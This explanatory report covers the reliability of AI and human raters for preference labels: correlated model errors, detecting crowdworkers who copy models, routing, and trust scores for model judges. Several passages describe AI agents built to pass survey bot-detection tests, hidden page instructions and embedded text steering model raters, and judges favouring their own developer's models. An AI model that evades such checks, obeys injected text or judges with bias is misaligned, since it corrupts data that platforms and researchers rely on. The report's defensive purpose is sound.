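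The tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were. One designer who knew all five tests and could practise on them built an agent that was never caught, although it didn't try to get past one of them. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Platforms should therefore keep such tests secret and change them often. However, the best single test was based on how people type, which reveals little about a rater who only clicks. The researchers also warn that their tests may miss people who use a model to help them answer.

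Researchers disagree about whether this threatens online research as a whole. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat and mixes up separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The results from the seven platforms partly support both sides, because agents that can pass ordinary checks clearly exist, but the best platforms seem to have few of them.

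### One model asked many times

A platform that uses a model rater openly can ask it about the same pair as often as it likes. A hundred calls to one model produce a hundred labels, but they resemble a hundred accounts run by one person. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much independent evidence they contain:

effective number of ratings = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of ratings and r is the average correlation between their errors. Every rating counts in full if r is 0, while all of them together count as one if r is 1. With 100 ratings and r = 0.3, the effective number is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3. Even a million ratings would hardly raise that number, because it can't exceed 1/r.

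Measured correlations between a single model's repeated ratings are higher than 0.3. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged each answer ten times, under three sets of instructions. On the main test set, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most repetitive model, the formula implies that doubling the ratings from ten to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

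Repeated calls to a model remove some of the random variation in its ratings. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each judgement 50 times and found that the gains from further calls shrank after about 20. But errors in how a model interprets a question will usually recur from one call to the next.

Methods like Dawid and Skene's can count this repetition as evidence of accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted a similar model that treated the ten ratings as independent. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, instructions and test set, and its 95% uncertainty interval for wrongly accepted answers never contained the figure calculated from human labels. A version that allowed for correlation between the ratings did much better on the main test set, where about 90% of its intervals contained the right figure.

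### Different models with similar mistakes

Models from different companies still make many of the same errors, which limits the benefit of combining their votes. Kohli's nine models came from seven developers, yet the average correlation between their errors on preference pairs was 0.44, so their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. A majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while Kohli estimates that nine independent raters with the same individual accuracies would have reached 99.5%. Reweighting the votes with Dawid and Skene's method gave the same 92.7%.

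In a harder task about how two sentences relate, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Other studies report similar correlations. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 model set-ups to check labels for online shopping. The correlation was 0.53 between set-ups from the same model family and 0.34 between set-ups from different families. *RoPoLL* (2026) compared the scores that 13 models gave to chatbot answers. The correlation was 0.49 on two HelpSteer datasets, which people had labelled, and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled. The *RoPoLL* figures are correlations between scores, so they include agreement on answers that really are good.

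| Source | Ratings per item | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez, one model | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–1.8 |
| Kohli, preference pairs | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *RoPoLL*, HelpSteer | 13 | 0.49 | 1.9 |

Panels can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members, although on preference pairs the best single model, at 95.5%, beat Kohli's panel. But a platform needs pairs with known answers to pick the best model in advance. If it has none, a panel gives it some protection against choosing a poor model.

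Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two, but a platform that treated them as separate raters would have counted nearly the same votes twice.

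### People can be correlated too

Human raters are not fully independent either, especially if they work for the same firm under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material could change which answers raters prefer. In its example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Under the formula, each group is equivalent to about 9.6 independent raters, and the whole workforce to about 48.

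This is a hypothesis with invented numbers. The researchers say nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. But the example shows that even a weak correlation matters when groups are large.

They also separate correlation, which makes an average less precise, from a shared shift in opinion, which moves the average itself. Suppose 20% of labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer. That answer's overall share rises by 3 points, and hiring more raters under the same conditions won't remove the shift.

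It isn't clear whether human raters' labels are more or less independent than models'. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But this estimate comes from drawing labels at random from a pool of 100 per item, without tracking who gave them, so it can't show whether particular raters share habits. Ten labels from a real group of colleagues might be worth fewer.

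### Using a model to find raters who copy models

A platform's own model can help to expose raters who secretly use one. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, extend the payment rule that rewards agreement beyond chance. The platform first asks a model to label the pairs. It then compares raters separately on the pairs where the model chose left and those where it chose right:

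score = agreement on the same pair − agreement on different pairs with the same model label

This example uses only pairs where the model chose left, and assumes that the left answer is better in 80% of them and that honest raters are right 90% of the time. Two honest raters then agree 82% of the time when they judge the same pair and 62% of the time when they judge different pairs, so their score, the difference between these rates, is about 0.20. A rater who copies the model always answers "left" here. Their label matches an honest rater's 74% of the time whether or not the two judge the same pair, so their score is zero. Two copiers always agree, even on different pairs, so they also score zero.

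The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced up to 20% of the raters with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, and others with simulated ones who answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. They then measured how often an honest rater scored above a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Their method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.68 for Dawid and Skene's and between 0.65 and 0.70 for the other methods. In the worst tenth of trials, the older methods fell below 0.5, so they ranked cheats above honest raters more often than not.

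The test favored the method because both the copiers and the platform used GPT-4. A copier who used a different model was harder to catch, since the platform's labels didn't account for all of that model's tendencies. The method also can't reliably catch someone who reads the answers and then mixes their own judgement with the model's. Some honest raters scored below the average cheat, so a low score is a reason to test someone further, not to remove them immediately.

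### Sending difficult pairs to people

To save money, a platform can have two models label every pair and send a person only the pairs on which they disagree. The weakness of this kind of routing is that nobody sees the pairs on which both models make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how common these are:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

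Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. If each model is wrong on 20% of pairs and r is 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of pairs, so about half of each model's errors never reach a person.

A common way to reduce shared errors is to choose a second model from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly.

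A more accurate second model can help as much as one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's. In the example, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but using a second model that is wrong 15% of the time reduces them to 8.1%.

Some errors that models share can be found without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models accept both claims, each has made a mistake. For preference pairs, a platform could repeat a pair with the answers swapped, as it can with people. All nine of Kohli's models still favored the first answer somewhat, despite instructions not to. Swapping the answers also tests only consistency, so the platform should also send people a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree.

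A small sample of human labels can show how often a model is wrong, but not which of its answers are wrong. In settings where the model was at least somewhat informative, adding correct labels for 10% of items cut Zhang and Martinez's typical error in estimating the share of correct answers from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. The way they chose the sample probably made this result look better than it should. The labels didn't help identify which of the remaining answers were correct.

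The amount of human work a model can save is also limited. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half, even with the best statistical correction.

### When people follow the model's suggestion

Another approach is to show raters a model's suggestion and let them change it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Campero and colleagues that suggests people rely too heavily on AI suggestions, even wrong ones.

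Suppose raters are right 80% of the time by themselves and the model is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that raters accept the model's suggestion for half of the pairs without reading them, and judge the rest independently. The table shows the effect if three raters label each pair.

| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is wrong | 20% | 15% |
| Two raters agree | 68% | 79% |
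| The majority is wrong | 10.4% | 9.0% |
| The majority is wrong when the model is wrong | 10.4% | 64.8% |

When raters see a model's suggestions, they look more accurate and agree more often, so their trust scores rise. But they catch far fewer of the model's mistakes than when they rate unaided. The model alone would be wrong on 10% of pairs, and paying three people to review its suggestions only lowers that to 9%.

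A platform can avoid this by asking for the rater's own choice before it shows the suggestion, although that saves less time. It can also include gold questions with a wrong suggestion. The raters in the example would get 40% of these right, compared with 80% if they judged every pair themselves.

### Trust scores for model raters

The danger with human raters is that the same person returns under a new name, but a company that supplies a model rater may replace the model and keep the name. A platform should therefore attach the trust score to an exact version of the model, together with its instructions and settings, and start a new score when any of these change.

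Instructions can matter as much as the model. Zhang and Martinez normally gave their models a reference answer to compare with the answer under review. When they left it out on the harder of their two test sets, all seven models accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Smaller changes may be harmless, since rewording the instructions moved the accuracy of Kohli's panel only from 72.0% to 72.5%. But a platform can't know whether a change is harmless without testing it.

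A new version of a model can start with no influence, which would be unfair to a human newcomer but doesn't harm a model. The platform can give it 400 gold questions before it labels anything else. If it gets 90% right, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The questions should be private and fairly new, because public ones may have been in the model's training data.

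The old version's record is useful evidence, but it should get little weight in the new version's score. Suppose the old version got 900 of 1,000 gold questions right, and the new one gets 70 of its first 100 right. If the platform carries over the whole record, the new version's score is 970/1,100, or 0.88, and the decline barely shows. If it carries over 2% of the record, as 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones, the score is 88/120, or 0.73.

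Ordinary gold questions also don't test whether a model rater can be swayed by text written to influence it. In the survey study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, hidden instructions on the page led many AI agents to give answers that revealed they were AI. A sentence in one of the answers being compared could sway a model rater in the same way. Some gold questions should therefore include such text in the worse answer, and the platform can have a person handle real answers that address the rater.

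A model used as a judge may also favor particular companies. Kim and colleagues found that these models overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer. A leaderboard could keep a separate trust score for each developer's models, or stop a model from judging its own developer's models.

Finally, the platform has to limit the combined weight of similar models, much as Tournesol limits unverified accounts. With nine models and a correlation of 0.44, each vote should count as about 0.22 of an independent vote. Suppose each model is right 90% of the time and all nine choose the same answer. Treating them as independent gives odds of about 387 million to 1 that they are right, while the reduced weights give odds of about 80 to 1.
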